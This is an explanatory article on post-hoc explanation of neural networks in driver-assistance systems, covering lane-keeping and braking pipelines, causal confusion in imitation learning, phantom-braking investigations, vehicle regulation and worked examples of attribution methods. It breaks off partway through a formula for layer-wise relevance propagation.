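# Post-hoc explanation of driver-assistance AI: debugging, discovery and defence from lane-keeping to braking

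## What do the models behind lane-keeping and braking do, and what is a post-hoc explanation?

Driver-assistance systems steer, brake or accelerate a car while a human driver remains responsible for it. Many of them contain neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. Engineers set these numbers by training the network on examples instead of writing rules. The trained network can drive well even though nobody can understand its behaviour by reading the numbers. A post-hoc explanation is an account of that behaviour produced by a separate analysis after training, without changing the network. Engineers use one when, for example, a car brakes on an empty road and the log records the braking but not the reason.

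How much there is to explain depends on the system's design. The traditional design is a chain of separate programs, which is easiest to understand by following one camera frame through it.

### From camera frame to steering and braking

In this example, a car is travelling at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) in a motorway lane 3.6 metres wide. A neural network marks the pixels that belong to lane lines in each frame from the forward camera. A second program uses the camera's height and angle to project those pixels onto the road surface, which turns them into curves measured in metres. If the left line is 1.5 metres from the car's centre and the right line is 2.1 metres from it, the middle of the lane is 0.3 metres to the right. This distance is the offset. A simple controller calculates the steering angle by adding one constant times the offset to another constant times the heading error,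 which is the angle between the car and the lane. Engineers tune the two constants until the car settles in the middle without weaving. Even a small heading error matters, because a car that points one degree to the left at this speed moves sideways at 0.44 metres per second. If the car in this example is 1.8 metres wide, its left side reaches the line in about 1.4 seconds.

Automatic emergency braking works along the same lines. A network draws a box around an object ahead and labels it (car, cyclist, pedestrian), radar or the camera supplies its distance and speed, and a program computes the time to collision, meaning the time until impact if neither party changes speed:

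time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

If the car behind is travelling at 25 metres per second and the car in front at 10, the closing speed is 15 metres per second, and at a gap of 45 metres the time to collision is 3.0 seconds. To avoid a collision, the car behind must slow by 2.5 metres per second every second, which is ordinary braking. At a gap of 15 metres, the time to collision is 1.0 second and the required braking rises to 7.5 metres per second every second, close to the limit of tyres on dry asphalt. Engineers therefore set one time-to-collision threshold for a warning and a lower one for automatic braking. Higher thresholds reduce the risk of braking too late, but they also make the car brake for things the driver was about to steer around.

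A camera can yield the time to collision without measuring distance, because the image of an approaching car grows. The image's width in pixels, divided by the rate at which that width increases, equals distance divided by closing speed. The result is very sensitive to errors in the width. Through a lens with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide spans 40 pixels at 45 metres and about 41.4 pixels a tenth of a second later, which gives 2.9 seconds. If the network makes the second box one pixel too wide or too narrow, the answer becomes 1.7 seconds or 10.5. Real systems smooth over many frames and often add radar, but the example shows how a small error at the start of the chain can grow. If the network draws a box around a shadow, the car can brake for nothing even though every later program works correctly, a fault known as phantom braking.

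Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, sort the programs in such a chain into perception, planning and prediction, and control. Because each program passes a named quantity to the next, an engineer can look up the offset or the time to collision in the log and find the step that failed. For the network at the front of the chain, however, the log records where it put a box but not why. Errors can also accumulate as they pass from module to module, a known weakness of the modular design that Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) describe in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

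### End-to-end models and path scoring

An end-to-end model replaces most of the chain with one network that turns sensor data into a steering command, a braking command or a path. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, trace the idea to a neural driving model that Pomerleau built in 1988, before the modular cars that won the American desert and city races of 2005 and 2007. Engineers usually train the network by behaviour cloning. They record human drivers, feed the network each recorded frame, and adjust its parameters to shrink the difference between its output and what the human did.

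Nothing in that procedure requires the network to compute an offset or a time to collision. It may compute something equivalent. It may also rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicted the right answer in the recordings without being the reason the answer was right. From the steering command alone one cannot tell which. (In practice, as Kuznietsov and colleagues note, designers often keep a conventional controller at the end, so that the network covers perception and planning and hands over a path to follow.)

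Plain imitation can also fail when human drivers handle the same situation differently. Some pass a parked van on the left and others wait behind it, and a network that minimises its average error may choose a path in between, which leads into the van. For this reason, the planner, the part that chooses the path and speed, now commonly scores many candidate paths and picks the best. *DriveSuprim* (2025) describes the basic version. Engineers fix a list of candidate paths in advance and train a scorer on measures of quality, such as distance from the path the human took, or safety and obedience to traffic rules. On the road, the planner picks the path τ with the highest score s(τ, o), where o is the current sensor data.

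The list has to be long enough to contain a good path for every situation. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lengthened the list of an earlier planner of this kind from 1,024 paths to 16,384. The planner's score on a standard benchmark rose with every increase, from 85.0 to 87.4, but the next doubling exceeded the memory of a 48-gigabyte graphics card. To get around this limit, *SparseDriveV2* splits each candidate into a shape on the road and a speed profile. Combining 1,024 shapes with 256 profiles, all taken from clusters of human driving, gives 262,144 candidates. The network first scores shapes and profiles separately, which removes sharp turns on a straight road and high speeds in a jam, and then scores the remaining combinations more carefully. A list this dense leaves few gaps between candidates. *CoSel* (2026), which uses the same kind of planner, reports that in the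 median frame of its training data, the human's path is on average 0.06 metres from the nearest candidate.

Other designers have the network generate a few new candidates for each scene, arguing that a fixed list is too coarse. Sun and colleagues dispute the need for this, and their benchmark results give them some support. For explanation, the two designs raise the same question, because both decide by comparing scores.

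*PlanWAM* (2026) is an example of the generating kind. It produces 64 candidates and predicts six grades for each one. For one version of its benchmark it combines five of them as follows (taking logarithms, which leave the ranking unchanged):

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C)

NC is the grade for causing no collision, DAC for staying on drivable road, TTC for time to collision, EP for progress along the route and C for comfort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one path brakes gently behind a cyclist and gets 0.99 for both NC and DAC, 0.95 for TTC, 0.60 for EP and 0.95 for C. Its score is 9.46. A second path swings out around the cyclist and gets 0.90 for NC, 0.97 for DAC, 0.80 for TTC, 0.95 for EP and 0.80 for C. Its score is lower, at 9.04. The second path's greater progress gives it a higher total inside the bracket, but that total is multiplied by its lower NC and DAC grades,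 so a path with an NC of zero scores zero however fast and smooth it is.

Each named grade in a planner like this is itself the output of a network, so the names make the planner look more readable than it is. The TTC in the formula is a learned estimate of how the path would fare on a time-to-collision check, not a distance divided by a closing speed, and its name doesn't show which part of the image produced the estimate. The selection can also run in stages that apply different standards. *AXE* (2026) cuts 8,192 candidates to 256 and then picks one. It gives resemblance to human driving a weight of 1.0 in the first cut and 0.02 in the last. A path can therefore drop out early for a reason that would hardly have counted later, and an engineer who examines only the final comparison will miss that reason.

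### Recorded roads and driven roads

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give quite different impressions of such a model. An open-loop test compares the model's output with recorded driving, so the model's choices have no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in simulation or on a road, and its choices affect the situations it then faces. Zablocki and colleagues explain that scores on recorded data mislead because a driving model's actions alter its surroundings, so the situations it meets are no longer a fair sample of those in the test set.

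A small steering error shows the effect. Suppose the model always points the car half a degree too far left. In the recording, a human keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so every frame shows the view from the middle and the error stays at half a degree. On the road at 25 metres per second, the same error moves the car 0.65 metres sideways in three seconds. The camera is then near the line, where careful human drivers have recorded very few frames.

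Sun and colleagues report that their planner scores 92.0 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that grades planned paths in recorded scenes, and has a 70% success rate on Bench2Drive, where the model drives in a simulator. The two figures measure different things, so one should not be subtracted from the other, but failing three simulated routes in ten is a reason not to judge the planner by the 92 alone. Explanations call for the same caution, because researchers compute most of them on recorded frames, and these explanations therefore describe the model in situations that a human driver got it into.

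### Who is responsible, and which cars have learned planners

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale for how car and driver share the driving. At Level 1 the system provides sustained control of either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. At both levels the driver supervises and takes over at once when necessary. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under stated conditions, and the person in the driver's seat need not watch the road but must respond when the system signals them to take over. A Level 4 system needs no such person because it can bring the car to a safe state by itself, and a Level 5 system is also not limited to stated conditions.

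SAE International excludes emergency braking from this scale, along with lane-keeping assistance that only nudges the car back when it reaches the lane line, because these systems intervene only for a moment and leave the driving to the driver. People still commonly call them driver assistance, as they do Level 1 and 2 systems.

The Mercedes-Benz CLA is a clear example of a production car with a learned planner. According to NVIDIA, which supplies the software, an end-to-end stack does the core driving and a classical safety stack runs in parallel as a guard. Mercedes-Benz names NVIDIA as its partner for the assistant that drives from point to point in Western cities, and dpa-AFX's *Mercedes-Benz Wins German Approval For Point-To-Point Driving Assistance* (2026) puts that assistant, MB.Drive Assist Pro, at Level 2. The term "end-to-end stack" does not show how closely the CLA's network resembles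 the research planners above. Because the car has two stacks, an engineer explaining why it braked must first establish which one applied the brakes.

Being able to handle city junctions does not raise a system's level. Auto.cz's *Mercedes-Benz získal v Německu povolení pro asistenta, který zvládá celou trasu* makes this point about the Mercedes assistant and its nearest rival, Tesla Assisted Driving (until recently Full Self-Driving Supervised), which can both follow a route through a city but leave the driver responsible throughout. The older Mercedes Level 3 system covers far fewer roads and situations but ranks higher because it takes over the duty to watch the road.

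That duty changes when the human is no longer the fallback. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to notice when the model is wrong, even when it gives no sign of trouble. At Level 3, the system has to detect its own limits and request a takeover in good time, and at Level 4 it has to operate without human help. Some other component must then catch the faults that an alert driver would have corrected with a tug at the wheel. The hardware changes too. BMWBlog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists extra sensors and duplicate brakes, steering, power supply and control units.

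For now, BMW and Mercedes-Benz are putting more capable Level 2 systems ahead of Level 3. BMW has dropped the Level 3 option from its 7 Series, where it cost about €6,000 and worked only up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz's technology chief thinks the company pushed for Level 3 too early, according to HT Auto's *Mercedes-Benz backs away from Level 3 autonomy, focuses on Level 2++ tech*. Other carmakers are going ahead with Level 3. Volkswagen has a permit to test it in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims for deliveries in 2027, according to *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026). General Motors told the Associated Press, in *From 'Hands-Free' to 'Eyes-Off'* (2026), that it will let drivers look away from the road by 2028. Engineers thus have a year or two in which drivers still supervise most learned planners on sale and a wrong explanation does less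 harm than it will later.

### What makes an explanation post-hoc

Engineers can build a model that people can read from the start, instead of explaining a network afterwards. Examples are the steering rule with two constants and a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. Kuznietsov and colleagues observe that readable designs take extensive expert knowledge to build and may not scale to complicated decisions, and that a system made only of readable parts can still be too big for anyone to follow. Post-hoc methods avoid these problems because they leave the network's design and performance unchanged.

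A post-hoc explanation is less certain than one read directly off a transparent model, which is true of that model by construction. Zablocki and colleagues warn that a post-hoc explanation has no such guarantee, and that its makers may even have tuned it to persuade. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what really produced the output. A heat map that highlights the car ahead would look sensible to any driver, even if the network had braked because of a shadow under a bridge.

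Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation addresses one decision, for example why the car braked at a particular junction at 14:32. A global explanation addresses the model's overall behaviour, for example whether it reacts to brake lights or to the shrinking gap. Kuznietsov and colleagues add a middle category, the cohort, for a group of similar cases such as all braking events at night. People often confuse these scopes. For example, they may take ten heat maps that show a network responding to lane lines as evidence of its general behaviour, when the maps are evidence only about those ten frames.

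Post-hoc methods also differ in the access they need. Some need the network's internals, because they trace a signal backwards through its layers or read the activity of single units. Others only need to run the model with altered inputs and record the outputs, for example by covering one patch of the image at a time. Kuznietsov and colleagues say that post-hoc methods usually assume access only to the system, its input and its output, which fits the second kind better than the first. A manufacturer can use any method, but an accident investigator who has only the car is limited to changing what the camera receives and watching the steering wheel.

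Most of the work on driving uses three kinds of method. Attribution methods score how much each input, such as a pixel, contributed to one output, and usually show the scores as a heat map over the camera image. Counterfactual methods look for a small, realistic change to the scene that would have changed the decision, such as a green light in place of a red one. Representation methods examine the activity inside the network and try to match it with concepts, which are properties a person can name, such as "stopped vehicle ahead". The survey by Zablocki and colleagues also has a heading for translating an entire driving network into a readable model, but it lists no driving studies there, and Atakishiyev and colleagues still listed none in 2024.

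Engineers and researchers want these explanations for debugging, knowledge discovery and defence against adversarial inputs. Debugging means finding out why a model errs so that somebody can repair it. *Explaining Deep Learning-Based Driver Models* (Sesmero Lorente, Magán Lopez and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a purpose of explaining driver-assistance models, although the networks it examines monitor the driver for distraction and emotion and do not control the steering or brakes. Knowledge discovery is possible because a network is trained on more hours of driving than any person could review, so analysing it may reveal regularities in how people drive, or gaps and biases in the recordings. Zablocki and colleagues even suggest that if driving models come to outperform humans, their explanations could teach humans to drive better. Adversarial inputs are changes to the scene or the sensor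 data made deliberately to cause a wrong output. If an explanation shows that a lane-keeping network depends heavily on a narrow strip of road surface, its makers know that a few strips of tape would do the most harm there.

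## Why is testing the car not enough?

Engineers can measure how safely a car drives without knowing anything about the network inside it, by counting its failures on test drives and comparing the rate with that of human drivers. People who also want explanations point to gaps in this method. Test drives contain too few rare situations, a model can pass a test for the wrong reason, and when it fails, engineers can't tell from a count of failures what to change.

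### How many clean kilometres are enough?

Suppose a car completes n independent trials without a failure, and the unknown probability of failure in each trial is p. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would take extraordinary luck, so statisticians rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of p that gives it a chance below 5%. The largest value they cannot rule out solves the equation

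(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

If each kilometre counts as a trial, a carmaker must drive 30 million kilometres without any dangerous, needless braking to show that it happens less than once in 10 million kilometres. At an average of 50 km/h, that is 600,000 hours, or 250 days of non-stop driving for 100 cars. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million kilometres. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever engineers retrain the network, because the earlier kilometres were driven with a different model.

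Even 30 million kilometres give little information about any one rare situation. If a combination of low sun, wet road and cyclist occurs once in a million kilometres, the test fleet meets it about 30 times. Zero failures in 30 is still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10% in that situation. Simulation can supply thousands more examples, but only of situations that somebody thought to simulate. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a weakness that few people would have thought of. The network reacted better to other cars when their model and colour were more common.

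### Right answers for a wrong reason

More test kilometres also help less when a model passes by using a shortcut. The standard example is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second sees the same pictures with the dashboard covered. Both match the recorded driver closely, but on the road only the second brakes for a pedestrian. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light stays off until somebody brakes.

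Covering the dashboard may not solve the problem, because a network that receives the car's speed or recent movements can often infer whether the car was already braking. A model that just repeats the driver's previous action does very well on recorded data. Suppose an hour of recordings at ten frames per second contains 60 separate instances of braking. The model would be wrong for one frame at the start of each instance and one at the end, or 120 frames out of 36,000. It would agree with the driver 99.7% of the time, but it would never start braking on the road.

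De Haan and colleagues produced the effect on purpose in video games and simple control tasks. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but added a symbol to one network's screen images showing the player's previous action. In Pong, the network with the symbol was better at predicting the expert's moves in demonstrations it had not trained on, but worse at playing the game.

For driving, they cite Wang and colleagues' results from a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not. When it drove, however, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). This is weaker evidence than the Pong result because the collision counts varied widely and Wang and colleagues had not themselves traced the difference to causal confusion.

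The light and the driver's braking always appear together in the recordings, so de Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that requires intervention. They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs switched off. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, so ten inputs give 1,024. They then let versions with different subsets act, or ask an expert what to do where the versions disagree, and favour the subsets that do best. An engineer with a finished model can perform a related test, called ablation, by switching off an input or an internal unit and seeing what changes in the output. Ablation can show what the model relies on, but not whether it should.

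Codevilla and colleagues found a version of the problem in a more realistic setting, the driving simulator CARLA. They trained networks to imitate a program that drove well because it had the exact position of everything in the simulation. In the recordings, a car stopped at a red light in one frame is almost always still stopped in the next. The networks learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and some cars stopped and never moved again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

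As a partial fix, they also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, so that it would learn to use cues such as traffic lights and free road. Some cars still got stuck, but in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, the share of routes completed rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. It barely changed in regular traffic.

Later work has mostly refined the theory. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also calls the problem latching, and describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the brake light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds that the practical remedies, including the one by de Haan and colleagues, assume that the data the model receives contains such causes. If a driver brakes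 for a siren and the model has only a camera, no choice among camera inputs will recover the reason. Neither work tests this on a current driving model. A planner that learns from safety grades as well as human paths has less to gain from copying, which is a reason to expect less latching but doesn't show that it occurs less.

### Retraining without a diagnosis

When nobody knows why a model fails, collecting more data and retraining it can make it worse. Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the inertia problem caused a larger share of failures as the hours increased. In most of their test conditions, the networks trained on 10 hours performed best. The extra recordings were mostly ordinary driving, which strengthened the misleading pattern.

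Test results also depend on chance, because training starts from random numbers and presents the examples in random order. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in this randomness. One ran into other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when there was no danger and ran out of time. Across repeated training runs, the success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42%. An engineer who adds data, retrains and sees a fault disappear therefore cannot be sure that the new data fixed it.

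A diagnosis narrows the search for a fix. An engineer who knows that the network keeps the car stopped because its speed is low can collect recordings of cars pulling away, or change what the network learns to predict. This supports diagnosis in general more than any particular explanation method, though. Codevilla and colleagues recognised the inertia problem without a heat map, by watching the cars and thinking about the recordings.

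### Phantom braking on production cars

Phantom braking is the best-documented example of such unexplained failures on public roads. In February 2022, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into an estimated 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). By May, it had received 758 reports (NHTSA, 2022).

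The regulator closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, by which time it covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 incidents from the manufacturer. The complaints concerned adaptive cruise control and the functions built on it, not automatic emergency braking. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead. That ranges from gentle braking (10 mph over three seconds, or 1.5 m/s²) to braking as hard as tyres allow (20 mph in one second, or about 9 m/s²).

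NHTSA identified no collisions and judged the demonstrated hazard low. Tesla had issued software updates in February and March 2022, and the agency counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 by the time it closed the case. Reports tended to come in around recalls and media coverage, so the counts partly reflect public attention. NHTSA required no action from Tesla, but said that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a defect.

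The closing document gives two clues about the cause but no diagnosis. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, and some of Tesla's data was consistent with a link to the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. An engineer with access to the model could test the first clue by painting the shadow out of a recorded frame and running the network again. If the braking command disappears, the shadow helped cause it. The document mentions no such test.

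Honda's emergency braking has drawn more serious allegations. In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded an investigation of CR-V and Accord cars to an engineering analysis, its more thorough stage. The agency had 1,294 consumer complaints, and across all sources it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might relate to the alleged defect. Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles* puts the number of cars at 2.99 million. Honda suggested that some customers misunderstood the system. Many customers said dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal.

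NHTSA's questions to American Honda show how investigators look for a cause without examining the model's internals. The company's reply lists requests for the braking event stored closest to each incident, and for road features such as overpasses and construction plates. With enough cases, investigators might find that the cars often brake under overpasses, but they would still not know whether the shadow, the steel or something else triggered the braking.

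Another investigation concerns an estimated 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport cars. It began as a preliminary inquiry in March 2024 and became an engineering analysis in January 2025. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* lists 475 reports and three crashes. On 24 July 2026, *Product Update* (Blank, 2026) told Honda's dealers that software programming issues could cause unexpected deceleration in certain Accord and CR-V cars, and announced new braking software. It is unclear whether this will end the investigation of those models.

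The update covers the same models and years as a class action that went to trial in California. *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial* reports that the jury decided for Honda, which had argued that a braking system can be imperfect without being legally defective. None of this proves that a neural network was at fault, because "software programming issues" could equally mean a badly chosen threshold in an ordinary program.

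In France, the vehicle market surveillance service has been investigating phantom braking since August 2025, when a Peugeot 208 stopped abruptly on a motorway and caused a serious collision. Eleven drivers have since gone to court in Aix-en-Provence over cars from six makes. Caradisiac's *Freinages fantômes* reports that the suspected component is automatic emergency braking, mandatory on new vehicles since 2024, and that the ministry had not commented on the inquiry's progress. *Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'* (Topalidou, 2026) reports that the investigators are considering both software and sensor faults.

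Engineers can reduce phantom braking without finding its cause. They can lower the time-to-collision threshold or require the network to be more certain of an obstacle, but the car then also brakes later for real pedestrians. If they knew that a particular kind of shadow triggered the fault, they could correct the response to that shadow without changing the threshold.

### Judging the car by results alone

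The Tesla case also supports the argument that explanations are unnecessary. The regulator counted complaints and found that they had almost stopped. Medicine has a precedent, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked. A large fleet also makes it much easier to encounter rare situations. If each of those 695,000 Teslas drives 40 kilometres a day, the fleet covers almost 28 million kilometres daily, nearly the distance of the whole test programme calculated above.

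Engineers can also build a car that tolerates a network's mistakes. If two independent systems each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters, both miss it once in 100 million. Fixed rules can reject a path that leads into an obstacle, even if no one knows why the network chose it. The classical safety stack that runs beside the learned one in the Mercedes-Benz CLA has this kind of role. On this view, money spent on explanations would be better spent on another sensor. A false explanation could even lead engineers to release a faulty model.

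However, each of these protections depends on assumptions about why the network fails. In the example of two systems that each miss one obstacle in 10,000, if 1% of the first system's misses have a cause that also makes the second miss, such as glare in a shared camera, both miss together about once in a million encounters. That is a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming that their misses are independent. Engineers can look for shared failures in the statistics, but these failures are so rare that the rule of three applies again. They would know where to look if they knew what triggers each system's misses.

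Rule-based backups are particularly weak against phantom braking. A rule that forces the car to brake when an obstacle is close is easy to justify, but one that cancels the network's braking is far more dangerous, because the network may have detected a child the backup missed. Fleet statistics are available only after customers have taken the risk, and they become less relevant with each retraining because they describe the software that was running at the time.

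Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that explanations can contribute to safety analysis as well as to public trust, but acknowledge that few studies have examined this contribution. This is a strong argument for finding causes, but it does not show that post-hoc explanations reveal them. The value of these explanations depends on whether they are faithful to the model and whether engineers can use them to fix it. Outcome statistics remain the final check, because a model that its makers understand well can still drive badly.

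### What the rules require

Regulators have so far mostly asked for evidence about the car's behaviour and about the manufacturer's procedures. Four UN regulations set the main requirements for driver assistance and for the first Level 3 systems in the countries that apply them:

- UN Regulation 79 covers steering, including lane-keeping. It sets performance tests and requires the manufacturer to document its safety concept for the electronics.
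- UN Regulation 152 covers automatic emergency braking in cars and vans. It sets tests with car, pedestrian and bicycle targets, and requires a design that avoids braking when no collision is imminent.
- UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems. It requires the car to check that the driver is engaged, and the manufacturer to monitor the system in use and report safety-critical events.
- UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 automated lane-keeping. It requires a recorder that stores events such as activation, takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres.

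The braking tests show how little evidence an approval test can provide. Regulation 152 has required two successful runs per scenario, with a third attempt if one of the first two fails. With so few trials, the exact formula replaces the rule of three, and two passes in two attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78% in that scenario. The test therefore checks that the function exists, and the approval also has to rely on the manufacturer's documents. These details may have changed since, because the Council of the EU listed all four regulations among those up for amendment in June 2026.

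None of the four regulations requires a manufacturer to explain an individual output of a neural network. Regulation 157 requires a recorder, whose data can show that the system was active and requested a takeover four seconds before a crash, but not why the network failed to react to a lorry.

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, does not fill the gap. A network that acts as a safety component of a car can count as high-risk, but Article 2(2) exempts vehicles covered by EU vehicle-approval law from most of the resulting duties. The exempted duties include keeping logs and making the system transparent enough for its users to interpret its output. The European Commission must instead take these requirements into account when it writes further vehicle rules. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it covers areas such as recruitment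 and credit, not braking.

Two industry standards address causes more directly, although neither is law in itself. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a working camera and network mistake a shadow for an obstacle. Manufacturers that follow it are expected to identify the conditions that trigger such errors and to reduce the number of undiscovered hazardous situations. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends safety engineering to AI components, including their training data, testing and monitoring in use. Under either standard, a manufacturer can offer explanations as part of its evidence, but it can also rely on other evidence.

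The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two parallel texts because countries belong to two different UN vehicle agreements. One is a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. Countries under its agreement have six months to object, so it cannot yet be in force in October 2026. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into national law. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the pair the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

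GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, which requires a safety management system, monitoring after sale, and testing in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can do the whole driving task safely. The safety case must justify confidence in the system as a whole, but it does not have to explain each decision. An assessor would still have grounds to ask why the manufacturer believes it has removed the cause of a fault, and a tested explanation of the network would be one way to answer.

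## Which parts of the image moved the steering or the brake?

Attribution methods score how much each input contributed to one output. Researchers developed most of them for networks that classify pictures. A steering angle or a braking command is a number rather than a class, which changes what the scores mean.

### Explaining a number instead of a class

A network that detects cats scores each picture and labels it "cat" when the score passes a threshold, so explaining the label means explaining why the score passed. A braking command of 4 m/s² has no such threshold. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argue in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that the person asking for an explanation must therefore supply a reference value. One engineer may want to know why the car braked at 4 m/s² instead of keeping its speed. Another may know that cars usually brake at 3 m/s² at that spot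 and want to know what caused the extra 1 m/s². These questions can have different answers for the same frame.

A numerical output also has a unit, which the scores can share. If the scores add up to the output minus the reference value, an engineer can read them as amounts of braking, for example 3 m/s² for the lorry ahead and 1 m/s² for the cyclist beside it. This property is called completeness. Without completeness, the scores only rank the inputs. Letzgus and colleagues add that rescaling can make any set of scores add up but is unlikely to make them true.

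The sign of each score matters too, especially for steering. On a straight road the steering command is close to zero, but the left lane line may still push it to the right while the right lane line pushes it to the left, so that the two cancel. A heat map that shows only the size of each score hides these opposite effects.

### Six methods, one braking command

A small example is enough to show how the main methods work and where they part ways. Suppose a braking network ends in the formula

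f = min(1, 2v + 0.5s)

where f runs from 0 (no braking) to 1 (full braking), v is the evidence for a vehicle ahead and s is the evidence for a dark patch on the road, which is really a shadow. In one frame, v = 0.8 and s = 0.4. The total is 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8, the formula caps it at 1, and the car brakes fully. How much of the braking came from the shadow? The baseline, meaning the input to compare with, is v = 0 and s = 0, an empty and evenly lit road on which f = 0.

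The simplest score is the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly:

score of input i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Computing the gradients for all pixels takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. In the example they are (0, 0), because a slight change to v or s leaves the total well above the cap. Multiplying them by the inputs, as engineers often do, still gives zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a function with the same flat top to argue that gradients fail a basic requirement. The requirement is that if the frame and the baseline differ in only one input and produce different outputs, that input should get a nonzero score.

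Their own method, integrated gradients, avoids the flat top by starting from the baseline. The engineer makes a series of inputs that blend gradually from the baseline x′ to the real frame x, computes the gradient at each, averages the results and multiplies by the difference between frame and baseline:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the total grows as 1.8α and reaches the cap at α = 0.556. The gradients are 2 and 0.5 until then and zero afterwards. The vehicle therefore gets 0.8 × 2 × 0.556 = 0.89 and the shadow gets 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.556 = 0.11. These add up to 1, as completeness requires. In practice, the computer replaces the integral with a sum. With 20 steps, the gradients are non-zero at the first 11, which gives 0.88 and 0.11. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and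 recommend adding steps if it is further off.

Occlusion needs no gradients. The engineer removes one input and records how far the output falls:

score of input i = f(x) − f(x with input i at its baseline value)

Without the vehicle, the command is 0.2, so the vehicle scores 0.8. Without the shadow, the vehicle alone still produces 1.6 and the car still brakes fully, so the shadow scores 0. For real images, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square over the picture and recording the output at every position. The method works on a car whose software is secret, but a grey square on the road may look like the back of a van, and the network may react to that.

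Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the players who earned it. An engineer adds the inputs one at a time to the baseline, notes how much each one changes the output, and averages over every possible order. Written over subsets S of the other inputs, with N inputs in all, the formula is

score of input i = Σ over S of |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! ÷ N! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

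If the vehicle comes first, it adds 1 and the shadow then adds nothing. If the shadow comes first, it adds 0.2 and the vehicle adds the remaining 0.8. The averages are 0.9 for the vehicle and 0.1 for the shadow. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built the SHAP framework on these values. The computation grows quickly, since 16 image regions already have 65,536 subsets. Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit for exact values at 15 or 20 inputs, beyond which engineers have to sample.

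Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), works backwards from the output. It treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels:

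Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ ÷ Σⱼ zⱼₖ) × Rₖ, with zⱼₖ = aⱼ × wⱼₖ

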